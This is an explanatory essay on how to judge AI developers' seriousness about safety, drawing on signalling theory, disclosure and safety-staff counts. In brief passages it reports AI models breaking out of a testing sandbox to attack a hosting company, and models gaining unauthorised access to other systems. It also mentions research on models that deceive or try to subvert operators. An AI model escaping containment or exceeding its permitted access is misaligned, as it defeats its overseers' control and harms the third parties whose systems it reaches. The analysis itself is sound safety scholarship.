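# Judging how seriously AI developers take safety: large, well-funded labs and smaller safety-focused developers compared

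## The developers and the practices being compared

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. For the newest and most capable systems, much of that work happens inside the organisations that train them, called AI *developers*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and a few dozen other companies and non-profits train their own models. A *frontier developer* is one whose models are at or near the highest current level of general capability. Regulators, customers and prospective employees see only part of what a developer does about safety and have to infer the rest.

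### Which harms "safety" covers

Developers use the word "safety" for quite different things. It can mean preventing harm to people using a chatbot today, such as dangerous medical advice or a conversation that encourages self-harm. It can also mean preventing misuse, in which a person sets out to do damage and a model helps, for instance by finding flaws in a hospital's software or guiding work on a biological weapon. The most extreme worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act on goals that nobody intended and are capable enough that people can't stop them. Researchers call the underlying problem alignment. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* explains alignment as keeping a system's actions consistent with human goals, values and intentions.

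Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control when the company's shares began trading in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic had also listed 88 risk factors in its prospectus, the document that a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) quotes the first of them, which concerns models that behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". (Companies have a legal motive to disclose every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the entry is weaker evidence of concern than it looks.)

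Other developers worry less about extreme risks, or at least talk about them less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on everything from current harms to "existential safety", meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival. Its reviewers wrote that the leaders of Mistral, a French developer, consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. They found no evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, engages with existential safety on an ongoing basis, and they faulted three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for leaving the matter to government guidance. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and someone who thinks loss of control is far-fetched would say that it marks Mistral down for its leaders' opinions.

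People also disagree about military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The Institute's reviewers count this as a growing risk of present harm, while the companies evidently think defence work and safety are compatible. So two developers can each claim in good faith to take safety seriously while one is thinking of chatbots' effects on teenagers and the other of an AI system that resists shutdown.

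### From training to release

Current AI models are huge sets of numbers, called *weights*, which are adjusted automatically during training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People, other models or automatic checks score its answers and its attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety work can begin during these stages. For example, a developer can remove material on weapons from the documents and train the model to refuse certain requests.

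Things can also go wrong before customers have access to a model. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a "sandbox", the isolated computer environment that should have contained them, and attacked the software-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI later shut down parts of the training of a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also unreleased at the time. *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, an unsigned news report from Formosa Deportiva, describes both events.

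During and after training, frontier developers run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or to solve a laboratory problem that would hold up someone making a pathogen. They usually want to see the most the model can do, so they give it tools, let it try many times, and switch off its refusals, which could otherwise be mistaken for inability. They then compare the results with the developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

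The choice of test can make the same model look like a dramatic advance or an ordinary one. Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model at such tasks. On another, the two scored 42% and 30%. A test on which a model scores 100% also can't measure further improvement. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability "critical". Singh notes that testing can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious ones remain.

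Developers use many models internally before releasing them to the public. This is called *internal deployment*, and Anthropic now does it on a very large scale. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Staff also use it to run experiments, produce training data and automate evaluations and safety audits, so models already help check models. Since April, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has been worth more each month than its payroll (excluding pay in shares). That comparison is favourable to Claude, since list prices include a margin and the filing is meant to interest investors, but even at a steep discount the usage would amount to a lot of AI labour.

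Anthropic concedes in the same filing that using AI to build the next AI could pose a considerable safety risk. The company warns that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures to match, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Outsiders see very little of this internal use. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before using a model broadly within the company.

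Before release, a developer adds *safeguards*, such as refusal training and classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Staff may also watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. A developer that doubts these measures will be enough can choose a *restricted release*, in which only selected users get the model or its most dangerous functions. OpenAI did this with Astra. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while an initial set of trusted defenders gets looser limits.

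Some developers also invite *external testing*, in which people outside the company try the model, usually before it goes on sale. The developer writes a *system card* (some call it a model card), published with the release, which reports its safety tests and their results. This is often the only detailed account outsiders get.

How developers release their models also matters. Most of the largest American developers keep their best models on their own servers and give customers access through an app or a programming interface, so the developers can tighten safeguards later or withdraw a model. Mistral and DeepSeek became known for releasing models with *open weights*, which anyone may download. Independent researchers can examine these models closely, but anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

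A closed model's other safeguards depend on keeping its weights secure. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and could soon remove its refusals. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training their own model on its answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI labs training models this way.

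### Money and purpose are separate properties

Funding and a focus on safety are separate properties, although people often sort developers into rich labs and small, careful ones. A *well-funded developer* has billions of dollars a year to spend on models, whether from revenue, investors or a parent company. A *safety-focused developer* names safety as its main purpose. A developer can be both, either or neither. Anthropic is both. Meta is well funded but has a different main purpose. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is safety-focused but depends on donations. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, was neither when Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 275 employees and $435 million raised, probably in late 2023.

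Pasricha's count also covers Anthropic while it was still small. The company had grown from 85 to 300 employees within the year, but it had already raised more than $7 billion, so it never had the limited funds of a research charity. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Revenue rose from $41 million in all of 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company's stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

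Much of that money is already committed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic needs models to sell to meet these commitments.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, also doesn't fit the simple contrast, because it has few employees but a great deal of money for each of them. In August 2026 Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that SSI had just over 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, which is as much as $140 million per employee. (Singh, citing The Economist, gives $8 billion.) Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm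 Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026). That is roughly $27 million for each of its employees in September. About $5 billion of SSI's money came from the chipmaker Nvidia, and Globes expects SSI to spend much of that on Nvidia's processors.

OpenAI remains the obvious benchmark for large, well-funded labs. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new round in November at $1.25 trillion, after first hoping to raise $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion. CNBC's sources put the round at $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which also gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as about $10 billion.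 Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded as a small safety-focused rival, had higher revenue that quarter, at $16.96 billion.

OpenAI's headcount is less certain. Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in July, gives roughly 4,500 employees. That figure may be out of date, because Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported the same number in March along with a plan to reach about 8,000.

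Investors are also funding newer and foreign developers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions a round of about $12 billion that DeepSeek was close to completing in October. The table compares the main developers. The purposes listed are those the developers state themselves, mostly paraphrased, and a dash marks a figure that none of these sources gives.

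| Developer | Money | Staff | Stated purpose | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122 billion raised in March 2026, about $15 billion in November | about 4,500 (July) | Artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity | Interfax-Ukraine; Palazzolo |
| Anthropic | $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing | 5,300 (September) | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | The Tech Portal; International Business Times UK |
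| Google DeepMind | Parent company, Alphabet | – | AI built responsibly to benefit humanity | – |
| Meta | Parent of Facebook; seeking up to $95 billion in new equity | – | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* |
| xAI | $20 billion round, then a merger with SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in its listing | – | Understanding the universe | Nairametrics; The Tech Portal |
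| Mistral | Private investors | – | Open, adaptable AI for everyone | – |
| DeepSeek | Near a $12 billion round in October 2026 | – | Research towards artificial general intelligence | Nairametrics |
| SSI | $7 billion or $8 billion raised | over 50 (August) | "One goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Globes; Singh |
| LawZero | Donations | – | AI that is safe by design | – |

The purpose column needs more caution than the money column. OpenAI and Anthropic word their purposes in nearly interchangeable terms, and Google DeepMind's wording isn't far off. Anthropic earns the label "safety-focused" mainly because it goes further in describing itself. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells investors that it chose its legal form, the public benefit corporation, to fit a commitment to AI safety. Directors of such a corporation must weigh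 its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside the shareholders' profit. SSI words its purpose more bluntly than the others, but a blunt statement is just as easy to write.

Headcount is a poor guide to research effort. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the leading labs' open job listings in early March. Sales and related roles were the largest category at both Anthropic (31% of openings, up from 17% a year earlier) and OpenAI (28%, up from 18%). Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Listings show hiring plans rather than current staff, as Denain and Hutcheson note, but they suggest that much of the recent growth at both companies has been in sales. A developer with 50 employees and nothing on sale may have a larger share of its staff in research than one with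 5,000.

### Organisations that test or study models

Some of the best-known AI safety organizations are not developers. METR, a non-profit, measures how long and how difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use or train them. Redwood Research works on "AI control", i.e. ways of getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its operators. All three may train or modify small models for experiments, but none has a frontier model to release. Because they never have to choose between shipping a product and delaying it for safety, their good conduct is not evidence of how a small developer would make that choice.

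The line between developers and other groups is not always clear. Singh describes Conjecture, an alignment start-up that has investigated systems with bounded capabilities and reasoning that people can follow. A group like that becomes a developer once it trains such a system itself. Investors have recently made this much easier. According to The Economist's count, cited by Singh, founders set up 29 new research labs in two years and raised a combined $23 billion, though fewer than 35% of the labs had released a commercial product.

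## What seriousness about safety means and what counts as evidence of it

Almost every developer says it takes safety seriously, so the phrase needs a definition that some developers could fail to meet. *Seriousness about safety* means being willing to give up money, speed or reputation when safety requires it. For example, a developer gives up money and speed when it postpones a launch because of a worrying test result, and some of its reputation when it publishes an embarrassing account of its own accident.

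Readiness concerns what a developer would do if safety conflicted with its other interests, and much of the time the two don't conflict. Customers dislike chatbots that insult them or leak their files, so a developer that cares only about sales will fix those faults too. Outsiders learn most from cases where the safer choice is also more expensive. Readiness also comes in degrees. A developer might give up a week of sales to rule out a small risk but refuse to give up a year of sales to rule out a large one.

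### Competence, luck, law and opinion

A developer that is sincere about safety can still run a careless test. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally gave models internet access that they weren't supposed to have at that stage of testing, and the models gained unauthorised access to other systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a failure of competence, and it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. But careful testing takes staff time, and a developer that keeps making the same mistake has probably decided not to spend that time.

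Good outcomes can be luck. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and the model happens to be too weak to do so. Nobody is harmed, but the developer risked other people's lives. A serious developer can also have a bad accident, particularly if it works with the most capable models.

Obeying the law is weak evidence too, because an indifferent developer will also obey if the fines are large enough. A developer's actions beyond the legal minimum, or where nobody enforces the law, are stronger evidence.

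People often confuse seriousness with sharing their own view of the risks. OpenAI, for example, defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards in response. Fortune (2025) reports that the company connects this to a belief that AI will reach human-level ability gradually. Someone who expects a sudden leap will think early release is reckless, while someone who expects gradual progress may think holding models back deprives developers of useful warnings. OpenAI could hold its view sincerely, but the view is also very convenient for a company that sells access to models, so a better test is whether OpenAI restricts or withdraws a product when users reveal a serious problem.

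A harder case is a firm that thinks extreme risks are fanciful but works hard on present harms. Suppose it runs no tests for loss of control, but when it finds that its popular companion app encourages self-harm among teenagers, it closes the app for two months and loses a third of its subscribers. This firm is serious about safety by the definition above, because it accepted a substantial loss to prevent a harm it believed was real.

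Its opinion isn't absurd either. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes an "optimistic" scenario in which existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are extensions of familiar ones such as toxic output and deliberate misuse. Anthropic didn't claim to know whether that scenario or a much worse one was true. A critic who expects the worse one can fairly call the imaginary firm mistaken, even dangerous, without calling it unserious.

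I would add one condition, though.

The belief saves the firm the cost of testing for extreme risks, and people tend to believe what saves them money. So it matters whether the firm spends anything to test the belief, for instance by running a few dangerous-capability evaluations or letting a critic run them. If it refuses even that, the belief looks more like an excuse. It also helps to name the harm when calling a developer serious, because a developer that is ready to prevent one kind may not be ready to prevent another.

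### When an act separates serious developers from the rest

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied a similar problem: how employers can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones when they can't observe productivity before hiring. In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

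Reaching *y\** therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't do it if it costs them more than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. The more productive workers will do it if their cost, *y\**/2, is less than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone better at the job.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Let *R* be what a developer gains from looking serious, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. An act separates the serious from the unserious only if

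cost to a serious developer < *R* < cost to an unserious developer.

A delayed launch loses the same sales whoever delays it, but the net cost is lower for a serious developer because it also values the reduction in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay loses $500 million in sales and a reputation for caution is worth $300 million. A serious developer values the reduction in risk at $400 million, so its net cost is $100 million, less than the reputation is worth, and it delays. An unserious developer values the reduction at $50 million, so its net cost is $450 million, more than the reputation is worth, and it launches on time. If the reputation were worth $600 million, both would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing from the delay about which developer was serious.

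Many things that developers do for safety fail this test. A public statement of concern takes almost no effort or money, so anyone can make one. Other acts are profitable. Spence points out that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, makes them both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic notes that people debate whether this "really" was safety research, and argues that it was. Anthropic may well be right, but a developer with no interest in safety would have trained its models this way anyway.

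There may also be no act available that would work as a signal. In a variant of Spence's example, workers can get only one unit of education or three. One unit is easy enough for either group to get, and three are too burdensome even for the productive group, so neither works as a signal. A developer would be in the same position if its only options were to publish a policy or to stop training models altogether.

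An expensive act is evidence of seriousness about safety only if it is easier to bear for developers who are more serious. But wealth also makes it easier to bear, since a $500 million delay is a smaller burden for a developer with $100 billion in the bank than for one with $1 billion. Expensive acts are therefore partly evidence of wealth, and a comparison of large and small developers has to allow for that.

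Outsiders also rarely know how much a developer loses on balance by taking a safety measure. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Axios quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom. He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he also thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he was right about the researchers, the pause helped OpenAI keep staff, which offset some of what it lost by pausing.

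Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. But frontier AI developers are few and release models often, so one that gets caught exaggerating will find it harder to persuade people next time. Spence also distinguished signals, which people can change, from "indices", such as a service record, which they can't. A developer's past conduct is an index, but the developer can still describe it misleadingly. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of doing this by rewriting the history of GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

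Signals can also go out of date. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state might accept large sacrifices now because it expects far larger gains later from powerful AI, and a sincere state can change its mind or its leaders. Both problems carry over to companies. A developer that expects to make trillions from reaching some level of capability first could find it worthwhile to look cautious for years, and a sincere founder can leave or come under pressure from shareholders.

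### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender a loss if it backs down or breaks its word. This definition fits promises best. The condition derived from Spence is broader because it also covers a developer that accepts a loss up front.

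The study sorts signals by how the sender pays, using four types that come from a political science paper, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| Type | When the sender pays | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
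| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

One of the study's cases compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card* with GPT-4 in March 2023. It describes problems such as convincing falsehoods and advice on illicit activities, and the company's preparations for release. Researchers liked the card, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it worked less well as a signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key "research preview", and it ran on a model that customers were already using, but it set off a rush among competitors. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster.

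Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. Anthropic says it decided to use the model for safety research first, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. CSET treats the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. In its study, CSET says Anthropic was showing that it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

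The comparison is useful but a bit generous to Anthropic. It compares a document with a decision about whether to release a model, and a document nearly always requires less sacrifice. How much Anthropic expected to give up when it made the decision also matters. In the spring of 2022, the company was about a year old and ChatGPT had not yet shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Anthropic ended up giving up a lot by delaying, but it may not have known that it would.

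Anthropic's later conduct also suggests that signals can go out of date. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the claim that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to believe it wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic then released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. Other people remember the original statements as weaker, closer to a plan to stay at the frontier than a plan to stay behind it. Either way, the delay in 2022 is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do now that it is a much larger company and a delay would cost it far more revenue.

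Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the study came out in October 2023, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to it. According to Futurism, which cites an email seen by the New York Times, he told her that the study put OpenAI at risk during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner later said Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. According to The Decoder, Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and called the discussions a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days.

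This episode suggests that Altman put a high value on OpenAI's reputation for safety. In terms of the condition above, *R* was large, and a large *R* gives unserious developers more reason to imitate serious ones. The episode doesn't settle whether OpenAI was serious, because the chief executive of a very careful company might also be angry if a director publicly praised a rival during a federal investigation.

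### Claims that outsiders can check

Outsiders often can't confirm what a developer did, let alone what it cost. Accounts of Claude's early history, for example, rest largely on Anthropic's word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) examines how far developers can and do make verifiable claims about their systems, and how well other people can assess those claims. It defines a developer as "earning" trust when it provides evidence for a claim, and as "trustworthy" if it routinely provides enough evidence.

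Unlike "We put safety first", the claim "Two named outside groups tested this model for three weeks before release, with its refusals switched off" can be checked, because the groups can confirm or deny it. Brundage and colleagues caution that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement also matter greatly. A developer could also prove beyond doubt that it did something trivial, so judging whether an unserious developer would have done the same also depends on how much the developer gave up to do it.

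### How far one act should change an estimate

*Signaling*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes a definition of signalling as an action "more likely or less costly if the information is true". The "more likely" part allows a rough calculation. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Imagine 200 developers, half of them serious about safety. Suppose 95 of the serious developers publish a safety framework, and so do 80 of the unserious ones, because a framework is fairly easy to produce and customers expect it. Of the 175 developers with a framework, 95 are serious, or about 54%. Suppose also that 30 of the serious developers withhold a finished model on safety grounds at some point, but only 5 of the unserious ones do. Of those 35 developers, 30 are serious, or about 86%.

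| Act | Serious developers that do it | Unserious developers that do it | Probability of seriousness if a developer does it | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 54% | 20% |
| Withholds a finished model | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 86% | 42% |

The last column shows that failing to publish a framework hurts a developer's case a lot, even though publishing one barely helps. Only 5 serious developers go without a framework, compared with 20 unserious ones. Withholding a model is strong evidence of seriousness, but most serious developers never do it, perhaps because they never have a model that calls for it, so not withholding one counts little against a developer.

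The result also depends on how many developers are assumed to be serious at the start. If only 40 of the 200 were serious, 12 of them and 8 of the others would withhold a model, so the probability that a developer withholding a model is serious would be 60% instead of 86%. Nobody knows the real frequencies, and there are too few frontier developers to measure them well. The calculation is mainly useful for making people say how often they think an unserious developer would withhold a model.

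Several acts are weaker evidence of seriousness if they have a common cause than if they are independent. Suppose a developer does three things, each of which 60% of serious developers do and 20% of unserious ones. If the acts are independent within each group, together they favour seriousness by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, and raise a 50% probability that the developer is serious to about 96%. But if all three are the work of a policy department, and developers with such a department do all three while those without one do none, the second and third acts add no evidence and the probability rises only to 75%.

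Different signs of seriousness often have a common cause. A rich developer can afford policy staff, outside testers and long reports all at once, so counting them will overstate how serious it is compared with a small developer. A single decision can also produce several pieces of evidence that aren't independent. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities and published a 244-page system card for it, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

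### What happens when a signal becomes a requirement

Signals tend to weaken once people rely on them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a law requires every developer to publish a safety framework, and all 200 in the example comply, then having one doesn't change the odds that a developer is serious about safety. Similarly, in Spence's model, employers' expectations can lead everyone to acquire the same level of education, because anyone who went without it would lose more in wages than they saved. Since everyone has that education, it conveys no information.

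A grade can have a similar effect without a law. If a scorecard awards a point for publishing a policy, a developer can earn it with a vague one. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, warns that developers can easily nullify safety requirements if they treat them as boxes to tick.

Tests of models have the same weakness. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticised the process described in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. The writer suspected that the company would continue until enough tests passed and then release that version, although the card doesn't say so explicitly. A developer that works like this will always release a model that mostly passes its tests, whether or not the tests still detect the underlying problem. Using tests to find and fix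 faults is sensible, but a developer also needs tests kept out of training to check whether the fixes worked.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card acknowledges that this has happened to a standard test of how models handle requests for forbidden content, on which the company's recent models score almost perfectly. Those scores could reflect real progress.

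A compulsory test can prevent harm even though it isn't evidence of the developer's motives, and developers will still differ in how thoroughly they carry it out. Someone judging seriousness should give less weight to whatever the law or a popular scorecard demands, and more to acts that developers didn't intend as a show of safety. The release of ChatGPT, for example, affected OpenAI's reputation for caution because it wasn't a message about safety.

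### What silence shows

A developer's silence is the strongest evidence against its seriousness when disclosure would be easy and most serious developers disclose. In the invented example, a missing framework lowers the probability that the developer is serious from 50% to 20%. Where a law requires disclosure, silence may show that a developer is breaking it.

In other cases the inference is weaker. A developer may keep its biological-weapons tests secret because the details would help an attacker, and a firm with 30 employees may do good work that nobody has time to write up. Outsiders also can't see some costly decisions. For example, they can't distinguish a developer that shelved a dangerous model without telling anyone from one that never had such a model.

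Openness can also make a developer look worse than rivals that disclose nothing. In *Claude 4 You*, thezvi quotes David Manheim, who compares such a developer to the only car company that publishes how many people its cars kill or injure. That company would look "monstrously unsafe", but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down. Counting published problems therefore penalizes the developers that look for them. It would be fairer to compare what each developer checked before counting the problems it found.

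The silence of former employees can mislead too. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, as Hetzner describes. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Still, a reader in 2023 would have been wrong to take the lack of complaints as a good sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that he gave up his shares to avoid the agreement. This financial sacrifice is evidence that his criticisms were sincere.

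## Safety staff and computing power

Safety research takes people and computing power, and developers are short of both. Researchers and chips assigned to alignment can't be used at the same time to make the next model more capable, so how a developer divides them is fairly direct evidence of what it will give up for safety. Developers publish very little about how they divide them, so most of the figures are outsiders' estimates.

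### Three ways to count safety staff

People who count safety staff can report the number, the share of all staff or the share of research staff. The three developers in the table are invented, and each ranks highest on a different measure. For simplicity, all their safety staff are researchers.

| Developer | All staff | Researchers | Safety staff | Share of all staff | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
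| A | 5,000 | 2,000 | 150 | 3% | 7.5% |
| B | 500 | 400 | 50 | 10% | 12.5% |
| C | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 4% | 20% |

How much safety work a developer gets done depends mostly on the absolute number of safety staff. If two models are equally capable, testing whether they could help someone make a pathogen takes about as many people at a small developer as at a large one. A team of three can't do this testing well, even if it makes up half the company.

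The share of all staff who work on safety is easier to estimate than the share of researchers who do, but it depends on many things besides safety. If Developer B hired 500 salespeople, its share would fall from 10% to 5% without anyone leaving the safety team. Something like this is probably happening at Anthropic and OpenAI, where sales and related jobs were the largest category of openings in March 2026. Denain and Hutcheson found that technical jobs helping customers adopt AI had grown especially fast over the previous year, from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

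Research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings. If the company filled 1,000 jobs in those proportions, 120 of the new employees would be researchers, and even if a quarter of them worked on safety, they would be only 3% of the new staff. (This is very rough, because one listing can lead to ten hires or none, and some safety jobs aren't in research.)

The share of a developer's researchers who work on safety comes closest to measuring how seriously it takes safety, because many of them could work on capabilities instead. This share is also the hardest measure for an outsider to find out, since it requires knowing how many researchers the developer has and what each of them does.

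### What the estimates show

In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) tried to estimate how many safety staff the leading labs employed. The labs had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to look for safety staff in LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so about 3.4% worked on safety.

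The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary, puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave roughly 50 for Google DeepMind. Those numbers need confirmation, but if they are right, OpenAI had the most safety staff, though probably not the largest share of employees working on safety. It had about 4,500 employees in March, so 200 would be 4.4%. Olson puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000, which leaves about 2,500 people for Anthropic and xAI together. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, its 119 safety staff would be close to 5% of its workforce, and because some worked at xAI, the actual share would be higher. Anthropic had grown to 5,300 employees by the end of September, so it would have needed 265 safety staff by then to stay at 5%.

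Glass.ai's method could undercount or overcount safety staff. It missed people whose online profiles don't mention safety, but it included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", "fellows" on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay people for finding flaws. Most bug bounty participants are probably not full-time safety staff.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered its own number. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind described an "extensive team" across the company. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply.

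Anthropic has a point, because an engineer who builds the classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents may belong to a product team and have an ordinary job title. But a developer with very few safety staff could make the same argument, and Anthropic could have resolved the question by publishing a headcount and a definition of safety staff. Publishing a headcount wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. None of the four companies gave a figure, so the omission is not a reason to choose one over another.

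Counts of safety staff depend heavily on how safety work is defined. A narrower tally from September 2025 put about 40 people in technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It listed another 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for non-technical work such as policy. Glass.ai's count for Anthropic is three times the narrower one. If Mentat is right, OpenAI has about thirteen times as many safety staff as its technical figure, which moves it from last of the three to first.

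Six months of hiring may explain some of the gap, but probably not much. Glass.ai's count included people who keep AI tools secure and people who try to stop chatbots from triggering psychosis in users. A company with as many users as OpenAI presumably needs many of both.

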